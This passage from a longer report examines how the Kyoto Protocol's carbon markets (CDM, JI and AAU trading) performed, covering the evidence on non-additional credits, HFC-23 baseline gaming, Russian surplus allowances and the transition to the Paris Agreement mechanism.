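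More than half of these units were therefore allowances from other states with targets, including states with large surpluses. Japan did not want to pay for emissions that nobody would have produced anyway, so the sellers promised to spend the proceeds on further cuts in their own countries. Under these Green Investment Schemes, the buyer had to trust the seller to make the cuts, because the allowances were valid even if the seller did not.

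Austria, Denmark, Luxembourg and Spain had more protection. Their own emissions exceeded the national targets they had agreed within the European Union's joint target, but under Article 4 of the Protocol, every member of such a group complied if the group as a whole met its target. European law required members to take "the necessary measures", but Morel and Shishlov considered it vague about what would happen if one member missed its target while the group met its own. Austria and Spain thus bought units to meet commitments to their European partners, and probably would not have been held to account under the treaty if they had not.

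### Did cheap compliance keep states in the treaty?

A state that can meet its target by buying cheap reductions abroad has less reason to leave the treaty. Kyoto offers few chances to test this, because most members had no shortage of emission units and so faced no cost with or without trading. Canada is the most useful test because it had a large shortage and could have bought units, but left instead.

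Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and it took effect a year later, before anyone could have found the country in breach. The government argued that if Canada stayed, either thousands of people would lose their jobs or taxpayers would have to send 14 billion dollars abroad. Morel and Shishlov checked the figure. From Canada's emissions data they calculated that it was short of 728 million units, so the government had assumed a price of about 19 dollars each. The bill depends almost entirely on that assumption:

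| Price per unit | Cost of 728 million units |
|---|---|
| $19 (implied by the government's figure) | $14 billion |
| $5 | $3.6 billion |
| $0.10 (market price in 2014) | $73 million |

The government's figure was far too high in hindsight, but it was hard to foresee in 2011 that the price would fall so low. Credits still cost several euros when Canada made its announcement, so a few billion dollars would have been a fair estimate of the bill at the time. But Canada could have waited, because states had until 2015 to settle their accounts. Its shortage was larger than the 560 million credits left over in May 2013, so it would probably have bought AAUs as well. These purchases would have pushed the price up, but Morel and Shishlov expected only a limited rise because supply would still have exceeded demand.

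Canada did buy 441,302 CERs, less than a thousandth of what it needed, and 110,271 of these arrived after the announcement. The governing Conservatives had long opposed the treaty, so cost was probably not the only motive. But they evidently thought voters would object to paying foreigners. Trading lowers the total cost of meeting a limit, but it turns part of that cost into a visible payment abroad, which is easier to attack than the same sum spent at home. A frontier state that had to buy compute allowances from a rival could expect the same objection.

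The treaty included emissions trading largely to satisfy American negotiators, who had pressed for it, but the United States never joined. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 to oppose any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no commitments for developing countries. Trading could reduce the economic harm, though Ellerman and Decaux forecast that it would save the United States little unless developing countries accepted limits and joined the market. It did nothing to meet the Senate's demand for commitments from those countries. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, before any of the mechanisms had begun to operate.

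Japan stayed to the end of the first period and paid for its units. It then declined a target for the second period, 2013 to 2020, as did Russia and New Zealand, although credits were cheaper than ever by then. Russia declined despite having gained a large surplus from the treaty. So there is little evidence that cheap units kept reluctant states in Kyoto. They did make it easier for states that had already decided to stay, such as Japan in the first period, to meet their obligations.

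### What poor countries received

Investment in CDM projects exceeded 200 billion dollars by 2012, according to a UNFCCC figure that Morel and Shishlov cited. This figure includes the cost of projects that companies would have built without credits, so it does not measure what rich countries paid. Income from credits was much smaller. The CDM had issued 1.42 billion CERs by January 2014, which even at 10 euros each would have brought in about 14 billion euros. Some of that money went to traders and auditors.

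The evidence on technology is thinner. A 2011 assessment by the economist Raphaël Trotignon, which Stephan and colleagues summarised, credited the system with spreading low-carbon technology to host countries. But projects that burned off HFC-23 earned a large part of the credits, and they did little to modernise a country's industry. Sandbag, a British campaign group, objected that European steelmakers were subsidising foreign competitors by buying credits from those competitors' projects.

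African countries earned less than 2 per cent of the CERs issued by January 2014, and those south of the Sahara less than 1 per cent. Countries with low emissions have few large cuts to sell. Investors also preferred countries with stable governments and officials who knew the procedures. Programmes of small activities reached Africa more often. UNFCCC's *Distribution of CERs issued by Host Party* shows that Malawi, Uganda, Kenya and Rwanda were among the larger hosts of programmes by the end of 2023. But programmes have earned only about 3 per cent of all CERs.

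Countries that hosted few projects could still benefit from a levy. The Board withheld 2 per cent of the CERs from most projects for the Adaptation Fund, which pays for measures such as flood defences in developing countries. The levy on 2.47 billion CERs comes to at most 49 million, since projects in the least developed countries were exempt. Those credits would be worth almost a billion euros at 2008 prices but about 5 million dollars at the 2014 price, so the fund's income collapsed with the market.

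### How the CDM is ending

Governments agreed a timetable for closing the CDM at the November 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil. According to the International Emissions Trading Association, a business group, developers had until 30 June 2026 to request new CERs, and the Executive Board was to stop its main work on 31 December 2026 (IETA, 2025). The registry, which records who owns each credit, is due to shut in July 2027. Governments also moved 26.8 million dollars from the CDM's trust fund, and Carbon Pulse's *COP30* (2025) identified the new Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism as the recipient. The CDM had little business left by then. The Board issued 7.3 million CERs in 2025, according to UNFCCC, about 0.3 per cent of all CERs ever issued.

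The new mechanism comes from Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which nearly every country, rich or poor, makes an emissions pledge. Unlike under the CDM, a host that authorises another country to use a credit towards that country's own pledge must add the credited tonne back to the host's reported emissions. This prevents both countries from counting the same reduction and gives the host some reason not to sell credits too cheaply. The protection is weaker when the host's pledge is very loose, because the host then loses little by selling.

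Owners of unused CERs from projects registered since 2013 can move them to the new registry until the end of 2026. UNFCCC's *CERs administratively cancelled in the CDM registry* (2026), a list dated 13 November, includes 3,515 credits from a solar plant in Chile and 147,024 from a stove programme in Myanmar.

The projects themselves can also transfer and earn new credits, but only if the host government approves. After the Belém conference, Fastmarkets' *Article 6.4* put the potential supply from these transfers at about 980 million credits, of which 128 million had been approved. The conference had extended the deadline for approvals by six months, to 30 June 2026, partly because developers asked for more time. Jain's *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline* (2026) reported that only 415 of the 1,512 projects and programmes that applied had approval by that date. China and India, which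 had earned three-quarters of all CERs in the CDM's busiest years, together withheld approval from nearly 1,000. They may have preferred to keep the reductions for their own pledges, which was not a concern for hosts under the CDM.

At the next conference, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, governments could not agree on an overall political declaration. They adopted 46 other decisions, including some on carbon markets under Article 6, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. One decision moved the Adaptation Fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, where it will receive 5 per cent of the credits from the new mechanism. Power Shift Africa's *COP31 resolves the Transition of the Adaptation Fund* reports that the fund has 455 million dollars available for grants and faces requests for at least 1.9 billion, and that new pledges at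 Antalya came to 50 million, the lowest on record.

Governments also argued at Antalya about how strictly the new mechanism should count reductions. Its rules require cautious estimates wherever the true figure is uncertain. Under an early draft decision, described in UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules*, the mechanism's Supervisory Body would study whether combining several cautious assumptions was cutting the number of credits too far. A group of developing countries that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia had complained that the combined requirements could make projects unworkable. The European Union and Switzerland opposed lowering the standards, as did Senegal, a potential seller of credits.

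## How many of the credited reductions would have happened anyway?

The share depends on the kind of project. About half of the credits for Indian wind farms probably went to farms that developers would have built anyway, whereas a factory had little reason to burn its HFC-23 unless someone paid it to. Nobody has a reliable figure for the whole CDM, because the careful studies cover only a few types of project.

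### What a bad credit does to world emissions

In the earlier example, State A had to cut 40 million tonnes. It cut 16 million at home and bought allowances for the other 24 million from State B. Suppose A instead buys 24 million CERs from projects in a country without a target. If all the credits are additional, A emits 24 million tonnes more than if it had made all its cuts at home, the host country emits 24 million less, and the world total stays the same. If half the credits come from projects that would have gone ahead anyway, A still emits 24 million tonnes more, but the host's emissions fall by only 12 million, so world emissions are 12 million tonnes higher.

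In general, a state that buys $N$ credits, of which a share $a$ is additional, adds

$$N(1-a)$$

tonnes to world emissions. If the credits cost 10 dollars each, A pays 240 million dollars for 12 million tonnes of real cuts, or 20 dollars a tonne, and its official accounts show full compliance.

*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts offsets with ordinary subsidies. If A had made all its own cuts and given the projects a grant of the same amount, it would have wasted half the money but gained no right to emit more. World emissions would have fallen by 12 million tonnes instead of rising by 12 million.

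The arithmetic holds only if the buyer uses each credit to emit one more tonne. Under Kyoto, buyers often did not, at least at first, because most states with targets and many European installations had more units than they needed. The extra emissions might then come years later, or never if governments cancelled the spare allowances. The number of non-additional credits is therefore easier to estimate than the harm they did.

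### The tests of additionality

The Executive Board's standard procedure let developers argue either that their project would not be profitable enough without credits or that some other obstacle would prevent it. Developers then had to check the argument against what other companies were already building.

The argument about profit is called investment analysis. The developer calculates the project's internal rate of return, the yearly return on the money invested, with and without revenue from credits. The project passes if its return beats a benchmark only with that revenue.

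Suppose a wind farm costs 100 million dollars to build, runs for 20 years and earns 11 million a year after running costs. Its return is about 9.1 per cent. Credits worth 1.5 million a year raise that to about 10.9 per cent, so if the benchmark is 10 per cent, the farm passes the test because it needs the credits to reach the benchmark. But if the developer privately expects stronger winds and earnings of 12.1 million a year, the return without credits is 10.4 per cent and the farm should fail. The developer can change the result by understating one forecast by 9 per cent, and an auditor cannot see what the developer privately expects. According to Calel and colleagues, design documents often relied on subjective arguments or left out the data behind the calculation, and even when the data were included, the authorities could not verify them.

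In barrier analysis, the developer names an obstacle other than low profit, such as banks that refuse to lend or a lack of trained technicians, and argues that credits help overcome it. The developer of La Esperanza, the Honduran dam, relied on this argument. The argument is easy to make because almost every large project faces obstacles, but many companies overcome them without help.

In common practice analysis, the developer checks whether similar projects already exist without credits. International Rivers raised this kind of objection when it pointed to seven other small hydroelectric plants in Honduras. The result depends on which projects count as similar and how wide an area the developer considers. The test also becomes less useful as the CDM becomes more popular. If nearly every wind developer in a country applies for credits, there are few uncredited farms left to compare with.

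### Why nearly everyone gained from a yes

Approval of a project brought developers revenue, buyers cheap credits and host governments new investment, and none of them lost anything if the reduction was not real. India's approval authority judged projects by their contribution to sustainable development. According to a leaked 2008 American diplomatic cable that Calel and colleagues quote, the authority's secretary publicly admitted that it took the "project developer at his word" on additionality. He also chaired the CDM's Executive Board at the time.

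Developers chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for rejecting projects risked losing customers. The Board had no stake in any one project, but the treaty's member states chose its members. The members also had little time. In 2012 they had to decide on nearly 15 registration requests per working day, and the average request took 17 days.

Calel and colleagues counted how many applications passed each stage. Host governments approved about 65 per cent worldwide. Auditors forwarded almost all of those for registration, and the Board accepted more than 95 per cent of the requests. Host governments therefore stopped most of the applications that failed, although they had the least reason to care about additionality.

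The cost of applying for credits increased the share that went to projects that would have happened anyway, because it discouraged some of the projects that needed the credits but few of those that did not. Suppose credits would bring a project 10 million dollars and an application costs 3 million. A project that needs 8 million to break even would end up 1 million short, so its developer does not apply. A project that is already profitable would gain 7 million, so its developer does.

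### Wind farms in India and China

Calel and colleagues found a way to identify non-additional wind farms without estimating profits. In 2011 a developer built a 91.8-megawatt wind farm with CDM support at Jangi, in the Indian state of Gujarat. That same year, another developer built a 7.5-megawatt farm without support ten miles away at Surajbari. The Surajbari site was 3 miles farther from the nearest substation and less windy, with each installed megawatt expected to produce about 5 per cent less power. Larger wind farms also cost less per megawatt because some planning costs are fixed. Since investors were willing to build at Surajbari without credits, they would very likely have built at Jangi without them too.

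The researchers applied this reasoning to 1,346 Indian wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, 476 of them registered with the CDM. They located each farm by village, estimated its output from hourly wind data and calculated its distance from the grid. They counted a registered farm as clearly non-additional if someone had built a smaller, less windy and more remote farm without credits in the same state and year. They found 257 such registered farms, which accounted for about 27 million credits, or 52 per cent of all credits for Indian wind power.

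Calel and colleagues also compared the Board's choices with 100,000 simulated lotteries, each of which gave credits to the same number of farms per year at random. In 99.6 per cent of them, clearly non-additional farms received fewer credits than under the CDM. They trace this mainly to the Indian authority, which favoured large farms in good locations because such farms produce more clean electricity, although they also need credits least.

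The method assumes that farms built in the same state and year differ in no other way that matters much for profit. That assumption would fail if, for example, the registered farms had hidden costs. Calel and colleagues tested this with about 200 approved applications that they could not match to any existing farm. Many of these farms were probably never built because they were unprofitable even with credits, so few should look clearly non-additional if the method works. Only 6.8 per cent did, compared with 54 per cent of the registered farms that were built.

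They also repeated the analysis with stricter comparisons. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Comparison | Credits to clearly non-additional farms (millions) | Draws in which a lottery did better |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 27.0 | 99.6% |
| Only developers who had already registered a CDM wind farm | 17.5 | 70% |
| At least two worse farms built without credits | 14.4 | 80% |
| Worse farm in the same district and year | 12.8 | 82% |
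| Only part of each farm counts as non-additional | 8.3 | 28% |
| Worse farm in the same village and year | 4.2 | 70% |

Calel and colleagues regard the 52 per cent as a minimum, because they miss a non-additional farm if nobody built a worse one nearby without credits. But the table shows how much the figure depends on the comparison. The same-village test is the strictest about local conditions, but its result is low mostly because few villages had both kinds of farm. The test that counts only part of each farm is a more serious challenge to the figure, because it allows for the possibility that a developer would have built a smaller farm without credits, which would make the credits partly additional. The evidence that a large share of the credits was non-additional is strong, but the exact share is less certain.

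The evidence for China is weaker. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) relies on a chapter from a 2015 doctoral thesis, in which Chan and Huenteler compared 1,494 CDM wind projects with 557 others. If the CDM projects had needed the credits, they should have been less profitable than the others, but Chan and Huenteler found no statistically significant sign of this. Calel and colleagues had also considered studying China but could not identify any wind farms there without CDM support. The two teams evidently disagreed about which Chinese farms belonged in the comparison group, so the quality of that group is uncertain.

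Both results make sense given how wind farms earn money. Indian states guaranteed a price for wind power that averaged about 3.55 rupees per kilowatt-hour for the CDM farms, or roughly 79 dollars per megawatt-hour at 45 rupees to the dollar. If each megawatt-hour replaced power that emitted 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a credit price of 10 dollars a tonne would add 9 dollars, or about 11 per cent, to the farm's revenue. Some farms need the extra revenue to attract investors, but many do not, and a bank will hesitate to lend against a credit price that may collapse.

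A factory that burns HFC-23, by contrast, earns nothing from doing so except credits, so the gas projects were much more likely to be additional than wind farms. The European Union nevertheless banned HFC-23 credits in 2013, for other reasons, and continued to accept credits from older wind farms.

### Factories that grew

An investment can be additional without reducing emissions. Suppose a coking plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year and installs waste-heat recovery equipment that cuts emissions per tonne of coke by 10 per cent. Coke becomes cheaper to make, so the plant expands its output by 20 per cent. It now emits 108,000 tonnes. A baseline calculated for the larger output would be 120,000 tonnes, so the plant earns 12,000 credits although its emissions have risen by 8,000 tonnes.

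*Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, a working paper by Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), found signs of this in Chinese manufacturing. It combined CDM records with official data on firms' fuel use and output, and compared firms that had sold credits with similar firms that had not. According to the researchers' own summary, *Paying to pollute* (VoxDev, 2025), firms that sold credits had forecast a 20 per cent fall in emissions when they applied, but their emissions rose by 49 per cent over four years. Emissions rose by 25 per cent among firms that applied but were not approved.

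Chen and colleagues used a model of investment decisions to separate the effect of the CDM from the rest of the 49 per cent. They attribute 35 percentage points to selection, meaning that firms which were about to grow anyway were more likely to apply and to win approval. They attribute the other 14 points to growth that the projects themselves caused, as in the coking example, and only these are emissions that the firms would not otherwise have produced.

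The division depends on the model, and it seems at first to conflict with the finding that emissions per unit of output stayed flat, since a factory that has become more efficient should emit less per unit. A comparison of firms also cannot show whether a growing factory took customers from its rivals. If it did, part of the increase in its emissions would replace emissions elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues estimate that trade in these credits was worth 7 dollars a ton to the Chinese sellers and 14 dollars a ton to the European buyers, while the extra emissions did 89 dollars of damage. They put the world's net loss at about 65 billion dollars. The loss depends on the price they attach to climate damage, but even a quarter of the damage they estimate would cancel out the gains from trade.

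In an earlier study of Indian industry, Liu and Martin (2016) also looked at which firms applied. They compared the firms behind more than 600 CDM projects, in areas such as energy efficiency and fuel switching, with other manufacturers. They suspected that firms might apply because their emissions were already falling and they could sell those cuts, but found no evidence of this after allowing for size and industry. Their result is consistent with the Chinese one, where the selected firms were expanding.

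### Estimates for the whole mechanism

The best-known estimate comes from *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a study for the European Commission. Cames and colleagues examined how developers and auditors applied the rules, and judged how likely each type of project was to produce reductions that were additional and not overstated. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2017) summarised the findings when the Commission released the study in April 2017. Cames and colleagues judged that 85 per cent of the projects they covered, and 73 per cent of the credits those projects could supply between 2013 and 2020, were unlikely to deliver real and additional reductions. They gave a high rating to only 2 per cent of projects, according to *New study reveals that the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) is not working* (2017), a post on an energy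 law blog.

These percentages are judgements of likelihood, not measurements. Some projects in a group rated "unlikely" to be additional may still be additional, so the percentages do not show that 73 per cent of the credits were worthless.

Carbon Market Watch also warned that the doubtful credits could add more than 3.5 billion tonnes to world emissions by 2020 if buyers used them. If 73 per cent of credits were doubtful, projects would have had to produce nearly 5 billion credits in eight years to reach that figure. The Executive Board issued only about 1 billion between January 2014 and August 2026 because demand had collapsed, so most of the extra emissions that the rules allowed never happened.

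Calel and colleagues made a similar extrapolation, calculating that the CDM would add 6.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if all its projects were as bad as Indian wind farms. But they expected the CDM to have generated 10.65 billion credits by 2030, more than four times the 2.47 billion that the Board had issued by August 2026. A rate of 52 per cent applied to the credits issued gives about 1.3 billion tonnes. Both estimates assume that Indian wind farms are typical of projects as different as gas incinerators and landfills.

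Probst and colleagues took a more systematic approach, searching almost 65,000 publications for studies that compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar projects without credits or the same factory before it joined. They kept 14 studies covering 2,346 credited projects and 51 studies of similar activities without credits. For each type of project, they calculated the ratio of reductions supported by the research to credits issued. The types with usable estimates had earned 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued by the major schemes. They estimated that only about 16 per cent of these credits represented real reductions, leaving 812 million that did not.

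Most of the project types in the sample earned their credits outside the CDM, so this figure can't simply be applied to it. Some of the credits came from voluntary markets, where companies buy credits to meet goals they set themselves, and others came from a Californian scheme.

| Type of project | Real share of credits | Where the studied projects earned credits | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
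| Wind power in China | 0% | CDM | One study with 1,494 CDM projects |
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% | CDM and JI | Two CDM plants and plants in Russia |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% | JI | Two projects in Russia |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Almost all voluntary | 51 voluntary projects and one CDM project |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Voluntary | 48 projects |
| Forest management in the United States | 0% | California | 106 projects |

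Probst and colleagues recorded zero where researchers found no statistically significant reduction, so there could still have been a small one. Some factories produced extra waste gas in order to destroy it for credits, which explains the low figure for SF6 and the missing third for HFC-23.

Chinese wind farms are the only large group of CDM projects in the calculation. Indian wind farms are among the 2,346 projects, but Probst and colleagues left them out of the final percentage because Calel and colleagues had estimated only a minimum for non-additional credits. Industrial gas projects earned more than half of the CDM's credits up to January 2014, but the sample includes only two of them, both HFC-23 plants. Those two plants and the Russian ones did far better than the average. The real share for the whole CDM could therefore be well above 16 per cent, but there is too little evidence to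 say how far.

The study of the sample's only CDM cookstove project had the best research design. Researchers in India gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random, and found no significant difference in how much firewood the two groups used. Two-fifths of the households with a new stove also kept using the old one, and some may have cooked larger meals. Randomisation makes this good evidence about that one project, but other stove programmes may have done better. In the studies of stoves provided without credits, results varied widely and rarely matched the savings that credited projects claimed.

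### The case for the defence

Defenders of the CDM can fairly object that the evidence against it covers only some types of project. Researchers need a comparison group, so they study projects for which one exists. Probst and colleagues found no suitable study of waste management. Many landfill projects burn methane that nobody would otherwise pay to burn, so by the same reasoning as for HFC-23, they should be more additional than wind farms. Probst and colleagues also had no estimate for hydropower, which Calel and colleagues expected to supply about a quarter of all CERs by 2030. Hydropower is less likely to support the defenders' case, because dams sell electricity just as wind farms do. *Quantitative Assessment of Certified Emission Reductions from Non-additional CDM projects*, a working paper from Japan, lists hydropower, wind, gas, coal and waste heat among the types that researchers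 had most often questioned.

Calel and colleagues chose Indian wind power because experts had expected the CDM to make a real difference there, so it would be unfair to accuse them of picking an easy target. Around 2000, India had almost no wind power, and high construction costs seemed to be the main obstacle.

IETA (2017) replied to Cames and Harthan in a letter that the CDM's benefits "have far outweighed its shortcomings" and that it had steadily improved. Some evidence supports the claim of improvement. The Board revised its method for HFC-23 to remove the reward for extra waste gas. According to Probst and colleagues, a newer method for cutting nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants probably issues fewer credits than the plants' reductions warrant, as a cautious baseline should. But these changes came late. Most HFC-23 plants never used the revised method because they had stopped requesting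 credits by then. The Board also received the most registration requests in 2012, when it spent the least time on each.

Defenders of the CDM can also point to benefits not measured in credits. Chan and Huenteler found that Chinese wind farms in the CDM used larger turbines and more foreign technology than other farms. But if those farms would have been built anyway, the CDM may not be responsible for their turbines either. The argument is stronger for farms that did need support. Building them may have trained engineers, given banks experience in lending for wind power and created suppliers, which would have made later farms possible without credits.

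Calel and colleagues calculated that for this effect to make up for the clearly non-additional farms, each credit that went to any other Indian wind farm would have had to save 2.12 tonnes instead of one. The CDM would then have indirectly caused about half of India's uncredited wind power. An effect that large is possible in a young industry, but nobody has shown that it occurred. The CDM also moved money from rich countries to poorer ones, and Calel and colleagues accept that this may have done some good even where it did nothing for the climate.

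The price collapse created another uncounted benefit. NewClimate Institute's *Impacts of the Clean Development Mechanism* (2015) drew on a survey of 1,310 CDM projects and described projects that had stopped requesting credits but kept their equipment running. If such a project is additional, every tonne it saves without a credit is a net gain for the climate, because no buyer can use it to emit more. But a project that continues without credits may never have needed them. A wind farm's continued operation doesn't show whether it did, because its owner will keep it running once the turbines are up, whether or not credits persuaded the investors to build it.

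Critics and defenders also disagree about whether the CDM's record is a good guide to its successors. Carbon Mechanisms, a German website on carbon markets, noted that the Paris Agreement does not simply continue the CDM with slight changes. In their VoxDev summary, Chen and colleagues consider the Agreement's trading rules, and new credit schemes in China and India, similar enough to the CDM to repeat its problems. They would prefer a system that covers all sources and regulates emissions directly.

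Stricter tests would solve only part of the problem. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a page from Öko-Institut, the German research group that led the Cames study, describes many of the flaws as inherent in crediting. Developers will always know more about their plans than regulators do, and a test that catches more non-additional projects will also reject more additional ones.

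A regulator who cannot tell additional projects from non-additional ones could issue fewer credits to all of them. Suppose 100 projects of each kind each claim one tonne of reductions. Full crediting produces 200 credits for 100 tonnes of real reductions. Issuing half a credit per claimed tonne produces 100 credits, which matches the real reductions. But the additional projects depend on credit revenue. If halving that revenue makes half of them drop out, the regulator issues 75 credits for 50 tonnes of real reductions. Compared with full crediting, the excess falls from 100 credits to 25, but half the real reductions are lost.

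## How did baselines reward inflated emissions and lenient targets?

A project can be additional and still earn too many credits if its baseline is too high. Factory owners also have a reason to raise the baseline, because the more a factory would have emitted without the project, the more credits it can sell. Kyoto's looser targets similarly gave some states surplus allowances to sell.

### Refrigerant factories and HFC-23

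HCFC-22, the refrigerant whose production creates HFC-23 as waste, is also a raw material for Teflon. Before the CDM, factories in developing countries released the waste into the air. Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, worked out what credits did to a factory's accounts for each kilogram of refrigerant:

| Per kilogram of HCFC-22 | |
|---|---|
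| HFC-23 produced | 0.03 kg |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent (11,700 times as much) | 0.351 tonnes |
| Credit revenue at 10 euros per CER | 3.51 euros |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | 0.09 euros |
| Profit from credits | 3.42 euros |
| Wholesale price of the refrigerant | 1.60 euros |

A factory could earn more than twice as much from its waste as from its product. It could have thrown the refrigerant away and still made money if it cost less than 3.42 euros per kilogram to make.

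The nineteen factories that joined made nearly all of the developing world's HCFC-22 in 2005. They expected to earn 82 million credits a year, worth about 820 million euros at 10 euros each. Wara estimated that destroying all the developing world's HFC-23 would cost about 31 million dollars a year.

The Executive Board saw the danger early. It excluded new factories and limited the credits that existing ones could earn. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, describe the rule that applied to most of them. The Board looked at each factory's records from a few years up to 2004 and set a yearly limit:

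$$\text{HFC-23 eligible for credits} = \text{highest yearly HCFC-22 output} \times \text{waste ratio}$$

The waste ratio is the amount of HFC-23 produced per tonne of refrigerant. The Board used the lowest ratio in the factory's records, or 3 per cent if that was lower.

The weakness was that the Board had announced the HFC-23 programme in 2003, so managers had time to raise their output before the records closed. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year with a waste ratio of 3 per cent. Its limit would be 300 tonnes of HFC-23, or 3.51 million credits a year. If it makes 12,000 tonnes in 2004, the limit rises to 4.21 million credits. Over a seven-year crediting period, one year of high output could be worth 49 million euros. (A state that expected payment for forgoing AI training would have a similar reason to inflate its plans.)

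Wara found two signs that factories had done this. Output at the participating factories grew by 50 per cent between 2002 and 2004, when analysts had forecast 33 per cent. Their waste ratios also averaged 2.99 per cent, almost exactly the maximum, while DuPont had achieved 1.3 per cent at its American factory. Wara called this evidence circumstantial, and figures from Munnings and colleagues weaken it further. The average ratio at the 12 factories they studied was already 3.2 per cent in 2002, before the owners knew about the programme. The growth forecast was also too low. Analysts had expected all developing countries together to add about 26,000 tonnes of output a year, but China alone added 40,000 to 50,000 tonnes a year over roughly the next decade. Ordinary demand could therefore explain much of the growth, although Munnings and colleagues accept that some factories inflated their baselines.

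Credits also weakened the incentive to produce less HFC-23. In the example above, a factory that matched DuPont's ratio would produce only 130 tonnes of the gas and lose about 2 million credits a year. DuPont urged the Board to credit only what the best factories would have produced. Developers replied that their factories could not match that standard, and the Board compromised on 3 per cent.

The best evidence of gaming comes from the years after crediting began. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group objecting to the World Bank's defence of the projects, reported that several factories' refrigerant output matched the creditable amount each year, though it had previously been lower or more variable (EIA 2010).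 Growing demand cannot easily explain why a factory would slow down just when it reached its credit limit.

Munnings and colleagues nevertheless argue that the HFC-23 projects they studied probably had little effect on net emissions, because the limits stayed fixed while the market grew. For example, a factory that can earn credits for up to 300 tonnes of HFC-23 a year might have emitted 250 tonnes in 2007 and 350 tonnes in 2012 without the CDM. It would receive credits for 50 tonnes too many in 2007 and no credits for 50 of the tonnes it destroyed in 2012. The researchers estimated that the two errors nearly cancelled out across the 12 factories.

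Their estimate depends on how much the factories would have emitted without the CDM. In their three scenarios, total emissions from developing countries between 2002 and 2013 range from 84,000 to 145,000 tonnes of HFC-23. The uncredited reductions may also not have been a gain for the climate. If a factory stopped at its limit, a newer factory outside the CDM could have met the remaining demand and released its own HFC-23.

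Regulators acted before this debate ended. The Board suspended the crediting method in 2010 after its own expert panel confirmed major loopholes, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). New Zealand then joined the European Union in banning the credits. BusinessGreen reported that in one year before the European ban, credits from HFC-23 and adipic acid plants made up 84 per cent of the CERs that companies surrendered.

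The bans also removed the payment for real reductions. Munnings and colleagues warned that the factories would emit about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they left the CDM and stopped destroying the gas. National laws and pledges replaced some of the incentive, but EIA later reported that global HFC-23 emissions still reached a record 17,300 tonnes in 2019. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required its members to destroy HFC-23.

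### Russian factories without a limit

Two Russian chemical plants provide a cleaner test because they operated both with and without limits on their credits. Both make HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment. Three JI projects there earned 54 million credits by destroying waste HFC-23 and SF6, with each tonne of SF6 earning 23,900 credits.

According to Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin's *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (2015), two of the projects followed the CDM's method, including its limits, in 2008 and 2009. In June 2011, when credits still sold for more than 10 euros, they adopted new monitoring plans without those limits and applied the plans retroactively from January 2010. Waste gas rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011, to levels the factories had never reached before. Most of the increase came from a higher waste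 ratio, not from making more product. The third project, which Russia approved in 2011 or 2012, never had such limits, and its waste also rose well above historical levels.

Kollmuss and colleagues report that the projects received 28 to 33 million more credits than they should have, or 66 to 79 per cent of those issued for the periods without limits. The two SF6 projects also claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes of emissions a year, but Russia had reported national emissions of only 28 to 53 tonnes a year between 2000 and 2007.

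Kollmuss told The Daily Star that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the timing. The timing is still strong evidence, because production of both gases at both sites changed when extra waste began to earn extra credits, and an unrelated technical fault would be unlikely to affect all four production lines at that moment.

Russia had to give up one AAU for each of these credits, but it had billions that it did not need.

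### Surplus allowances sold as project credits

Russia's target was 100 per cent of its 1990 emissions, although its emissions had already fallen 39 per cent below that level when it signed the treaty. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that by the end of the first period, all states together had a surplus of 13 billion AAUs. Russia had 5.7 billion of these, about a third of its allocation, and Ukraine had more than 2.5 billion, or 57 per cent of its allocation.

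Such a surplus removes the penalty for issuing bad JI credits. The table compares two states that each issue 1,000 credits to projects that don't reduce emissions. The first state is based on an example from Kollmuss and colleagues.

| | State with a strict target | State with a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned amount | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Emissions if it makes no cuts | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| AAUs left after it issues 1,000 credits | 9,000 | 9,000 |
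| Cuts it must make | 3,000 instead of 2,000 | None |
| Change in world emissions if the buyer uses the credits | None | 1,000 more |

The first state has to make up for the bad credits by cutting its own emissions further, while the second still has 3,000 spare AAUs, down from 4,000.

Governments could have sold the surplus AAUs directly, but demand was limited. Companies in the EU Emissions Trading System could use JI credits but not AAUs, and some governments hesitated to buy AAUs from states with large surpluses. A state could therefore reach many more potential buyers by converting its AAUs into JI credits.

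Kollmuss and colleagues examined a random sample of 60 JI projects. They judged that the claims of additionality were implausible for projects that had received 73 per cent of the sample's credits, and questionable for another 12 per cent. About 95 per cent of all JI credits came from states with a large surplus. Their headline estimate follows from these figures:

$$872 \text{ million credits} \times 0.95 \times 0.73 \approx 600 \text{ million tonnes}$$

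JI may have allowed world emissions to rise by this amount. European companies had used more than 560 million of the credits by April 2015, so about 400 million tonnes of the total was within the European system.

Kollmuss and colleagues acknowledge that the 73 per cent is a judgement based on public documents. The estimate also assumes that buyers used every credit to emit more and that the host states would never have used the surplus themselves. The assumption about host states is reasonable, because 91 per cent of the credits came from states that probably could not use their surplus later. The assumption about buyers is less certain, as it was for CDM credits.

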